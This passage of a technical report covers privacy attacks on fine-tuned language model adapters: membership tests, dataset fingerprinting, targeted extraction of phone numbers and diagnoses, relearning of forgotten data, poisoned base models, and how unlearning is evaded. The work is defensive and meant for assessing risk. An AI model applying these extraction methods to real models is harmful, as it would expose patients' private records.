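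Chen and colleagues then found a way to limit the influence of extreme tokens. They slide a short window along the text and, at each stop, compare the two models' total losses inside it. The membership score is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model's loss is lower, averaged over several window lengths. Each window of a given length counts equally, however large the difference in loss. Across eleven datasets, this identified 14.6% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best of thirteen older attacks.

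Three months after the EZ paper, its three authors and a colleague replaced hand-written formulas with a trained classifier. Anyone can fine-tune a public model on public text and so produce as many labelled examples of training and non-training text as they like. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, did this with ten models and three text collections. They trained a small classifier on 154 measurements per token, such as the difference between the two models' losses, and tested it on models and texts it had never encountered. For a LoRA adapter on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the shares of training texts identified at a 1% false-positive rate were:

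| Training text | Loss test | Loss compared with base model | EZ score | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 5.6% | 8.2% | 54.0% | 84.8% |
| WikiText | 3.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 66.6% |
| AG News | 1.2% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 25.7% |
| Program code | 5.2% | 12.2% | 19.2% | 25.9% |

Each row compares attacks on a single adapter. A vendor that tested the WikiText adapter with the EZ score in January 2026 could have reported that the best available attack found 8% of the training data. By April, another attack found 67% from the same adapter. The individual figures are noisy because each threshold depends on about five false alarms among 500 texts, but that noise is too small to explain the WikiText difference.

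The same study weakens the case for relying on LoRA as protection. In a test with half the learning rate of the earlier XSum experiment, the trained classifier identified 80.9% of the training texts of a fully fine-tuned Llama-2, a slightly smaller share than it identified for the LoRA adapter on Mistral. The two base models differ, but the results show that a LoRA adapter can leak as much as a fully fine-tuned model of the same size.

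A newer attack isn't always stronger. On program code, the EZ score beat the newer classifier for some models, so a careful tester would run several attacks and report the highest result. A later attack could still find more. Setting an upper limit on what any attack can find requires a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which has to be built into the training.

Measured rates can also be too high if the training and comparison texts differ in ways other than membership. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for membership tests, describes "blind" methods that never consult the model but still outperform published attacks on some older benchmarks by picking up differences between the two sets of texts. The experiments above largely avoid this problem because the researchers drew both sets from the same collection. A hospital testing the vendor's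 adapter would need comparison letters from the same wards and years as the training letters. If it compared 2023 training letters with 2025 letters, it could mistake the effects of a new template or a newly approved drug for evidence of membership.

The trained classifier worked poorly on text that the base model already predicted well, probably because that text was in the base model's original training data. That may be why the AUC for the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 fell to 0.781 on WikiText. Confidential hospital letters are unlikely to have this protection. Ran and colleagues found that two changes to training reduced detection without making the model less useful. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during each training step, and the other was leaving certain layers out of the adapter. Neither change guarantees protection or helps an adapter that the vendor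 has already trained.

Withholding the base model does not prevent the test either, if the system shows token probabilities. Lu and colleagues place similar text before the record and measure how much the model's prediction of the record improves. The prediction improves little for a record from the training data, because the model has already learned most of what the added text provides. On a set of medical conversations, this reached an AUC of 0.942 without a base model. Their simplest version builds the added text by masking or rewriting parts of the record itself, so it needs no other documents.

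### What someone can learn without any letters

All of these tests need a record to check. Someone who buys the vendor's old servers or downloads a leaked adapter may not have one, and the vendor itself would have none after a complete deletion. Both can still examine the adapter for traces of the training data as a whole.

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 rank-16 adapters on a base model with 0.8 billion weights. The data came from 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, programming, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane trained two adapters on each dataset, using the same 1.5 million tokens but different random choices. Rane then trained simple classifiers to predict an adapter's domain and tested them only on adapters from datasets not used to train them, so that they had to identify medical data in general, for example,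 rather than one familiar medical dataset.

The classifiers used three kinds of evidence. The first was 48 statistics about the sizes of the adapter's weights. The second was the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." The third was the text the model wrote in reply to those prompts, along with some token probabilities.

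| Evidence | Domain identified (guessing: 20%) | 95% interval | Dataset identified (guessing: 5.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 42% | 19–64% | 100% |
| Internal activations | 61% | 42–81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42–86% | 94% |

The intervals are wide because there were only 18 datasets, and the interval for weight statistics includes the result expected from guessing. The result for outputs stayed at 64% when Rane removed the token probabilities and kept only the text. Hospital staff who can only type prompts into the drafting tool therefore have enough access for this kind of inference.

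An adapter's weights contain at least as much information as its outputs, because anyone with the weights and the base model can generate the outputs. Rane's 48 statistics measure the size of the adapter's changes but not their direction. *W2T* (2026), a study of what researchers can read from LoRA weights, reports that simple classifiers could predict attributes of the training data, such as the emotions expressed in a set of comments, from a numerical summary of the weights alone.

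The classifier that identified datasets almost perfectly had already learned from one adapter trained on each of the 18 datasets, and it only had to match a second adapter to the right one. Rane later trained a third adapter per dataset on a fresh sample, which for most of the datasets overlapped little with the first, and the classifiers still matched 98% to 100% of these adapters correctly. The adapters therefore recorded features common to the whole dataset, not just details of the particular examples. An outsider with no comparable data couldn't identify the vendor's source this way. A hospital could, in principle, train adapters on its own letters and on other hospitals' letters, then check which ones an unlabelled adapter resembles.

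In the vendor's case, the domain is no secret, since everyone knows what the drafting tool is for. The domain could be sensitive for a law firm if someone could tell from its adapter that the firm had been working on a particular kind of takeover. But Rane chose domains that are easy to tell apart and expects two medical specialties to be harder to distinguish. The study also used only one small base model.

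### Recovering topics, substitutes and proportions

A different method can supply actual words, not only the domain. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned and base models on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, rose the most with fine-tuning. It then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. About 1,000 web passages, cut to 30 tokens each, are enough.

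They applied this to a model that other researchers had trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in program code. The resulting words included "culinary", "Bakery" and the Chinese for baking. They then grouped words that rise together, which separated the baking words from the programming words and also produced a group of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. Hospital letters have distinctive headings too, so a similar comparison might reveal their template.

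A harder test used a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are scored, and then to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate". The words alone do not show what the model believes about chocolate, and which beliefs the method detects depends on the web text used. With Spanish or multilingual passages, it produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish that it had missed with English passages.

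Applied to the vendor's adapter, the method would probably list terms that occur in many letters, such as common diagnoses, the hospital's abbreviations or the name of a ward. It ranks words by how widely fine-tuning raised their probability, so a surname that appears in one letter is unlikely to reach the top. Kocher and colleagues did not test it on adapters trained on medical records or on documents from thousands of people.

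Other methods use the weights to search for documents similar to the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called SELECT, which starts with the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights. For each document in a large public collection, SELECT computes the direction in which training on it would change the model's last layer. It then builds up a set of documents, one at a time, whose combined changes best match the actual difference.

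They tested whether these substitutes could replace the real training data. A model trained on the real data to sort AG News items into four topics reached 88% accuracy. A new model trained on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model, reached 66%, and one trained on 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT reached 80%. On other tasks, the substitutes fell further short. For sorting articles into fourteen categories, accuracy was 40% with random passages, 60% with SELECT and 88% with the real data.

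The substitutes hardly resembled the originals. Compared with random passages, their vocabulary overlapped slightly more with that of the real data (85% versus 82%), and they scored only slightly higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. An outsider could use SELECT to build a rival drafting tool from public medical text, but would learn little about the hospital's patients from the chosen documents.

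The method becomes more threatening if the collection that the outsider searches contains the real records. When the researchers mixed the original training texts into the collection, the selected set came closer to the original data as the share of these texts grew. If an old backup of the letters leaked among millions of other files, someone might be able to use the adapter to find the letters. However, the experiments compared complete model files, and SELECT uses only the last layer, which an adapter may leave unchanged.

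*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the training data came from each of several known categories. The outsider needs a list of the categories and some sample documents from each. WARP blends the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions to create a series of intermediate models. For each one, it measures how strongly training on each category's samples would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. A small network, trained on models whose training mixtures are known, turns these measurements into estimated shares.

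Huang and colleagues tested this on training sets of 5,000 examples, as many as the vendor has letters, with between 3 and 10 categories. The average error was 0.046 for BERT, a small language model, and 0.104 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. If one category's true share were 40%, a typical estimate would be about 5 percentage points off for BERT and 10 for GPT-2. On BERT, a simpler version without the trained network had a larger error (0.086) than estimating the shares from each sample's drop in loss (0.063).

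For a hospital, the categories could be specialties, and the estimate might show what share of the letters came from psychiatry. Huang and colleagues have not shown that this works at the vendor's scale. Their largest model has about a fiftieth as many weights as the vendor's base model, and their categories were labels such as news topics and review ratings.

None of these methods identifies individual patients, but they can help someone choose whose letters to test for in the training data. If the adapter's characteristic words suggest that the letters came from a cancer ward, for example, that person would know to look for letters about its patients.

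## Can the training text itself be recovered?

Extraction is more dangerous than membership testing because it can supply facts that the attacker doesn't have, such as a telephone number or a diagnosis. Someone who runs a membership test already has the patient's letter. Published results on whether extraction works on LoRA adapters seem to conflict. In one experiment, the models copied almost nothing from their training text, even when every document appeared 20 times. In another, the models reproduced a third or more of the phone numbers that appeared in only one training email.

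### Two experiments with opposite results

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on scientific papers from 2023. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so its original training data could not have included them. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, with ten passes over the data. They then prompted each model with only a start-of-text marker and collected 1,000 outputs. They used a plagiarism detector to find the closest matches among the training papers and record exact copying, paraphrase and reuse of ideas.

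One experiment tested repetition by replacing some papers with extra copies of others, keeping the total number the same. When each paper appeared 20 times, the smallest fully fine-tuned model paraphrased its training papers in more than half of its outputs. For the LoRA-tuned models, that rate stayed near zero at every size and level of repetition. A more lenient test, which scored how close each output was in meaning to the nearest training paper, gave a similar result. Even with 20 copies, the LoRA outputs clustered around 0.4 to 0.5, below the 0.8 that usually indicates strong similarity.

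This gap may arise partly because the adapters learned less. Wang and Li report a single learning rate for both methods, and the fully fine-tuned models also scored higher on the writing task.

The phone number experiment used emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal correspondence became public after its collapse. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which have 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The training set contained 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that included a phone number. Half of those 2,000 appeared once, and the other half was split into groups of 250 that appeared two, three, four or five times.

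For each phone number, they gave the model the email text before it and took the most probable continuation. They counted the attempt as a success only if every digit was right.

| Model | Number appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

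Qwen-2.5-1.5B has about as many weights as the largest GPT-2 model, so model size alone cannot explain why one experiment found almost no leakage and the other found a lot.

### What the prompt supplies

Wang and Li's test is untargeted, meaning that the prompt doesn't set the topic of the model's output. In the targeted Enron test, the attacker prompts the model with the text that precedes one particular secret.

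Invented figures show how much the prompt matters. Suppose the vendor's adapter gives a patient's telephone number a probability of 0.6 after the preceding 100 tokens of the letter, and has learned those tokens well enough to give each a probability of 0.9. The chance that the model writes all 100 unprompted is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so 1,000 unprompted outputs would probably never reach the number. If each token had a probability of 0.5, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰. An attacker who types in the 100 tokens will probably get the number on the first attempt.

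Free sampling therefore finds a training document only if the model has memorized nearly all of it. Such memorization is plausible for a fully fine-tuned model that has trained on each paper 200 times (20 copies in each of ten passes). Wang and Li's adapters didn't recite papers unprompted, but that result doesn't show whether they could have completed a paper from its opening.

Experiments that change the prompt and leave the weights alone support this explanation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models learned to list a patient's diagnoses from the history and laboratory results. The researchers then gave each model the opening of a training record and checked whether it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest.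 These are the results for a general-purpose Llama 3 model:

| Length of the opening | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 tokens | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The same fine-tuned model reproduced a passage twelve times as often with the longest opening as with the shortest. The table includes the untuned model for comparison because even a model that never trained on the record can predict some of what follows a long opening. Fine-tuning accounts for about 21 of the 28 percentage points in the last row.

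Li and colleagues trained cautiously, using a very small learning rate and stopping when performance on separate records no longer improved. They describe ordinary fine-tuning and mention no adapter, so the percentages may not apply to LoRA.

They also searched 10,000 outputs from the tuned Llama 3 model for identifying details and checked each one against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The names may include doctors as well as patients. The total is hard to interpret without the same count for the untuned model, since an output can match a record by repeating an age from its prompt.

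Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of identifying information, such as a history of substance use or which relative had spoken to the doctor. They also found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed. A vendor that ran similar software over its letters before training would probably leave some details of both kinds in the text.

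### Measures of copying, repetition and training length

Wang and Li's plagiarism detector and the Enron test also measure different things. The detector looks for passages that resemble a training document. If a model wrote an otherwise new letter containing one patient's real telephone number, the detector probably wouldn't flag it. The Enron test checks only the digits, which may be all an attacker wants.

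Repetition helps explain the high success rates in the Enron test but not the low rates in Wang and Li's experiment. Recovery from Qwen rose from 45% to 94% as the number of appearances went from one to five. The planted identifiers in the earlier capacity experiments also became easier to guess with repetition. Wang and Li's adapters showed no such increase with 20 copies. An untargeted test could miss stronger memory of a passage, because the passage comes out only if the model first produces everything before it.

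Short training doesn't explain their result either, since they made ten passes over the data, five times as many as the vendor. Al Sahili and colleagues describe their set-up without giving the rank, the adapted layers or the number of passes, so it is hard to judge how closely it resembles the vendor's run.

Which matrices were adapted may explain some of the gap. Wang and Li adapted only the attention matrices, and in the capacity experiments, adapters on MLP matrices stored more per weight. An experiment with a larger adapter on more layers recovered almost everything.

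Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, invented names and paired each with a ten-digit identity number. They trained rank-64 adapters on Llama-2 for 20 passes over 3,000 pairs. The adapters covered the attention matrices, the MLP matrices and the final layer that produces token probabilities. When prompted with a name, the model got an average of 9.79 of the 10 digits right before its first mistake, over five trials.

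Guessing random digits would get an average of 0.11 digits right before the first mistake. In the same study, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.12 on names it had not trained on, about the same as guessing. The adapter's success on the training names therefore came from memorization.

The set-up made memorization easy. The 3,000 numbers contain about 100,000 bits of information, and at the earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, an adapter of this size could hold roughly 3,000 times as much. Each record was at most 25 tokens long, and the identity number was nearly the only part that the model could not predict from general knowledge. A discharge letter contains hundreds of other details that compete for the same gradient steps, and the vendor makes only two passes over the data.

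Data formatting also affected memorization. For full fine-tuning, Segal and colleagues joined many short records into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Doing the same for LoRA reduced memorization so sharply that they could not test it meaningfully, and they trained LoRA on individual records instead. Two vendors using the same letters, rank and number of passes could therefore produce adapters that leak very different amounts because of a formatting choice that neither would think to mention in an attestation.

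To test a defence, Segal and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data and combined their predictions, so that a number memorized by only one model would rarely appear in the output. They also replaced most token scores with those of the base model. With LoRA, this cut the average number of correct digits from 9.79 to 0.39. The defence protects against people who can see only the combined output. Someone with the two adapter files could run either adapter alone and recover the numbers from the half it trained on.

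These experiments suggest that Wang and Li's low figure and the high figures from targeted tests are both sound. LoRA adapters appear much less likely than fully fine-tuned models to recite whole training documents unprompted, but they can complete specific details for someone who already knows the surrounding text. Running both kinds of test on the same adapters would check this directly. The targeted result matters more for the vendor, because people who want information about a patient usually already know something about that patient.

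### Separating real details from guesses

A recovered phone number is more useful to an attacker who can tell that it is correct. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether the model's own probabilities distinguish correct numbers from wrong ones. In the Enron experiment, correct numbers generally had higher probabilities, with an AUC of 0.906 for Llama and 0.913 for Qwen. More elaborate scores did little better. A simple classifier that used only the words, not the model, reached 0.642. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities could therefore discard many of the wrong answers.

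An attacker can also ask for several candidates and keep the most probable. Al Sahili and colleagues tried this on models that had not been fine-tuned, using a public benchmark of passages from the models' original training data. Recovery improved as the number of candidates grew to about 20, then levelled off. It also rose with model size, from 20% of passages for a model with 125 million weights to 71% for one with 6 billion. The benchmark uses passages chosen for being fairly easy to extract, so other text would give lower rates. But the increase with model size suggests that experiments on models with about 1 billion weights may understate the risk for the vendor's 7-billion-weight model.

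The Enron percentages may still overstate what fine-tuning added. The emails have been public for about two decades, so Llama and Qwen may already have trained on some of them. Colleagues in the same office also tend to share the first digits of their phone numbers. The paper does not give the untuned models' success rate alongside these results. That rate would show how many numbers the base models could already supply. The increase with repetition is stronger evidence of memorization, because the number of copies in the fine-tuning data could not have affected what the base models already knew.

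### What an attacker needs to know about a patient

The tests above usually assume that the attacker has the opening of a document, but an employer or a former partner is more likely to know a patient's age, job or last appointment. Ronaghi and colleagues tested attacks that use this kind of knowledge on the model described earlier, which they had trained on 378,035 notes from family doctors. The notes covered 26,948 patients at 192 American practices, and every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses.

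They prompted the model with increasing amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a clinical note. A second language model judged whether the note attributed a given diagnosis to the patient. A human reviewer then checked the cases in which the second model had relied only on symptoms, because it was often wrong about those. The table gives the AUC for how well these judgments separated patients with the diagnosis from those without it. The last column is the average over all six diagnoses, which also include depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

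| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details, plus the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
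| Appointment details, reason and the doctor's account of the illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Someone who knew only public facts did little better than guessing. Someone who also knew the appointment details did much better, and those details appear on an ordinary reminder letter and are visible to billing staff or members of the patient's household. Adding medical text from the patient's latest note brought no further improvement on average.

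A model might also infer a diagnosis from the patient's age and sex without having memorized anything. To check for this, Ronaghi and colleagues repeated the procedure on patients whose notes were not in the training data, matched for age, sex and number of notes. With public facts alone, the average AUC was the same for both groups. With appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data, and the gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. Most of the model's apparent ability to identify these diagnoses therefore came from the patients' own records.

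The 0.91 for abortion was calculated only from the 76 of 200 outputs that clearly indicated whether the patient had the diagnosis, so it doesn't mean that the model exposed nine in ten patients who had had an abortion. The HIV calculation likewise covers only 62 of 200 outputs. When given the appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient. However, nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the patients in the training data, so an attacker searching the whole population would probably get a larger share of false alarms.

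The model also reproduced text from the notes. When the prompt included appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one run of 30 tokens that exactly matched that patient's records. The prompt described only the latest visit, but these outputs drew on an average of 2.81 notes, and more than a quarter of the copied passages joined text from several of them. Someone who knew about one appointment could therefore obtain text about earlier ones.

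Much of this text was harmless. Templates accounted for 36% of the matching tokens, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared word for word in other patients' notes. About 5% of the passages appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Most of the text copied from the symptom checklist was template text, but the copied medical histories were mostly specific to the patient, and a test that looks only for names would miss them.

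Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the model trains on the same private passage repeatedly. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. A vendor that removes duplicate letters would miss this repetition, because the letters differ elsewhere.

### What the clinical study implies for adapters

Ronaghi and colleagues describe further training of the model itself and mention no adapter, so they presumably updated all 9 billion weights. They also trained much more heavily than the vendor did, making three passes over a billion tokens, which is about 250 times as much text as the 5,000 letters contain.

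The model had also begun to overfit. Its loss on unseen patients was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, and rose to 0.447 by the third, while its loss on the training notes fell from 0.192 to 0.112. Ronaghi and colleagues ran their tests after the third pass, but a vendor following common practice would have kept the version from the first. The rates of 95.9% and 0.91 are therefore evidence of what can happen after heavy training of a whole model, and the vendor's adapter may leak far less.

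The effect of the attacker's knowledge is more likely to carry over. A model trained to continue a document learns to connect the details at the top with what follows, whether training changes all its weights or only an adapter. Segal and colleagues' adapters linked names to identity numbers this way. A discharge letter begins with a name, a date of birth and the dates of a hospital stay. If the hospital tested the drafting tool with only general questions about patients, it would probably miss leaks that appear when someone enters those details in the format of the training letters.

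Staff may enter exactly those details in their work. If the drafting tool needs a patient's name and dates to write a letter, a routine request for a returning patient could unintentionally reproduce text from an old letter. The doctor might not notice, because the old text would describe the right patient.

Removing names before training would take away the most useful part of an attacker's prompt. Ronaghi and colleagues deliberately left names in the notes and acknowledge that this may overstate the risk for vendors who remove them. They also warn that removal is imperfect, since a rare occupation combined with a place and a family history can still identify someone. Their model also had no further training as a chat assistant. Such training might make a model less likely to continue a patient's note, but it could also make it more likely to answer someone who asks for private details.

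### Later fine-tuning can bring details back

The vendor will probably train its tool again, perhaps with letters from another hospital, but new training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical model with 7 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Given the first 50 tokens of a clinical guideline from its earlier training, the model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 7.9% afterwards. Most of the memorized passages were the same before and after, with up to 87% overlap when the prompts were longer.

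Later training can also make forgotten details easier to recover. *Sleeping Secrets* reports an experiment on models that had learned the email addresses of people in the Enron data. The researchers first trained the models on Wikipedia text, which made them less likely to give the right addresses. They then played the part of an attacker who had the resulting model but no genuine addresses:

1. Ask the model for the email addresses of a list of people, and collect several answers for each.
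2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model itself gives the highest probability.
3. Train a new LoRA adapter on those 50 answers, whether or not they are correct.

After this extra training, the models gave between 6 and 21 more correct addresses per 100 people tested. The largest gain was for a medium-sized GPT-2 model, which went from 42 to 63. The same model still reached 57 when the extra training used names that appeared nowhere in the original data, so the gain did not depend on training with the people being tested.

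The adapters could have produced this gain by teaching the model how company email addresses usually look. To check, the researchers attached the same adapters to a model that had never trained on the 100 addresses. It got 13 right both with and without the adapters, so 13 can be guessed from the name alone. Since the adapters did not raise that number, the gain in the other model depended on its earlier exposure to the data.

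The paper offers a mathematical explanation. Fine-tuning on one name and address changes weights that the model also uses for other names and addresses. Training on a generated answer also helps to recover a forgotten one if the weight changes that make each answer more likely point in a similar direction. The analysis shows that this can happen even when the generated and forgotten answers have no people in common, but it does not guarantee it for every model.

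The effect weakened sharply for names paired with random codes, which cannot be worked out from the name. It almost disappeared for models that had been through an unlearning procedure, which trains a model to suppress selected information. Patient record numbers are more like random codes than email addresses are, so this attack may recover few of them. The experiment did not test diagnoses or other free text from medical records.

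A leakage test result applies only to the version of the adapter that was tested. If the hospital finds no leakage in March and the vendor fine-tunes the adapter again in June, the March result is little evidence about the June version, even if the new training data contains nothing about the hospital's patients. The vendor also cannot rule out that someone who obtains a copy will fine-tune it later.

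Before training starts, an attacker may also be able to make fine-tuning memorize more by tampering with the base model before the vendor downloads it, or by slipping specially written records in among the letters. *Sleeping Secrets* describes earlier research in which a maliciously altered base model increased the leakage of private data from later fine-tuning. The vendor could fine-tune such a model normally, delete every letter and sign an accurate deletion log without knowing that the adapter had retained more than usual.

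## Does machine unlearning remove what was learned?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it resembles one that never trained on certain records. Suppose the vendor has trained the adapter, and 500 of the hospital's 5,000 patients then object to the use of their letters. The vendor wants to keep its drafting tool and remove only what those 500 letters contributed. The 500 letters are the forget set, and the other 4,500 are the retain set.

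Exact and certified unlearning methods offer stronger assurances, but most methods researchers apply to language models are approximate. They adjust the existing weights with a little extra training, and only test results support the claim that the information is gone.

### The goal of unlearning

In terms of the training function T from earlier, the goal is

U(T(all 5,000 letters), forget set) ≈ T(the 4,500 retained letters)

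where U is the unlearning procedure. The two sides can't match weight for weight because of the random choices in T. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, therefore compare the whole range of models that each side could produce.

The model on the right-hand side can still predict some of what the 500 letters contain. If one of them describes a routine knee replacement, a model trained on the other 4,500 would predict most of it, because it has seen many similar letters, but it would do badly on the patient's surname. Successful unlearning removes only the improvement in prediction that came from training on the letter itself, which is the counterfactual memorization defined earlier. A model that assigned very low probability to every word of the knee letter would be further from the goal, and its odd behaviour might reveal that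 someone had asked for the letter's removal.

Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole topic or behaviour, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, using a few examples of it. The goal of unlearning is a model that never trained on any example of the topic. The 500 patients need their own records removed. Removing everything the tool learned about HIV to erase one patient's diagnosis would damage the tool.

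The standard benchmarks differ in which goal they test. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, sort them as follows:

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Goal it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors | Removing particular records |
| MUSE-News | News articles | Removing particular records |
| MUSE-Books | Passages from one fictional universe | Between the two |
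| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge, such as biology and computer security | Removing a topic |

TOFU is closest to the vendor's case. Researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each invented author, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model fine-tuned only on the rest has certainly never been trained on the removed ones and can serve as a reference. But TOFU's answers are short, and a discharge letter contains far more detail.

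If the whole hospital withdraws, the forget set is all 5,000 letters and the retain set is empty. A model that never trained on the letters is the base model, which the vendor can get back by deleting the adapter. An unlearning procedure that kept the hospital's layout and abbreviations would not achieve the same result, because the adapter learned those from the letters too.

### How the main methods work

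**Gradient ascent** runs training in reverse, raising the loss on the forget set:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of L(forget set)

Each step makes the true next words less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so the objective has no built-in stopping point. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a question about which of an author's books reflects his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without that author invented a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A model that had collapsed under unlearning repeated the word "keen". The original model gave the gibberish a lower log-likelihood (−1.50) than the invented title (−1.00), so an objective that rewards low likelihood favors the gibberish.

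Gradient difference, or GradDiff, limits the damage by training normally on the retain set at the same time:

loss = −L(forget set) + α L(retain set)

The constant α sets the balance, which is hard to get right because the two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) pushes less hard as it succeeds. Let p be the model's current probability for an answer in the forget set, and p₀ its probability before unlearning. The loss on that answer is

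(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The multiplier is 1 at the start because p equals p₀. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. This makes the model less likely to collapse, although the objective still favours improbable text. SimNPO, a simpler variant, drops p₀ and adjusts for the length of the answer.

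**Training towards refusals** replaces the forgotten answer with "I don't know". One version, IdkNLL, uses the ordinary training loss on the refusal, and another, IdkDPO, trains the model to prefer the refusal to the true answer. AltPO, a related method, uses plausible false answers instead of refusals. Lu and colleagues point out that a refusal can reveal who asked for removal. A refusal also misses the goal unless a model that never saw the record would refuse too, as Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*

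**Altering internal representations** means changing the activations that pass between the model's layers. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which minimises

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ for the same activations before unlearning, u for a fixed random direction and c for its size. After unlearning, the later layers receive something close to noise for text from the forget set and roughly what they received before for other text.

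None of these objectives measures whether the information is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal in terms of the weights in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Under their definition, a patient's telephone number has been removed only if a different number would have made no predictable difference to the weights after unlearning. Otherwise, unlearning has only suppressed the number, and someone may find a way to extract it.

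### Rewording the question

Standard tests compare a model's answers to plain questions about the forget set with those of a reference model that never trained on it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, checked whether less straightforward questions would elicit more information from the models. They used four methods to remove what a model with 3 billion weights had learned about two TOFU authors. On the standard measure of resemblance to the reference model, which runs from 0 to 1, SimNPO scored 0.999.

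They then had another language model write questions in eight styles, such as claiming authority or asking the model to complete a sentence, and rewrite the ones that failed. By their measure, the share of attempts that drew out information the model was meant to forget ranged from 72.8% (for NPO) to 84.3% (for RMU), compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

These percentages probably overstate what the models retained. An automated judge counted any answer that scored above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak. A human annotator disagreed with the judge on three of ten sampled answers, and in two of those cases the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. In the showcase example, the model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Asking the reference model the same questions would show how many leaks were correct guesses.

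When Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 attempts leaked anything. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The test counted words shared with the reference answer, so it would miss a correct answer in Japanese if the reference was in English.

### Looking at the hidden states

A model can stop giving an answer while its hidden states, the activations inside it, still contain the answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical reason. The last step of a language model turns a list of activations R into one score per token:

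V = WR + b

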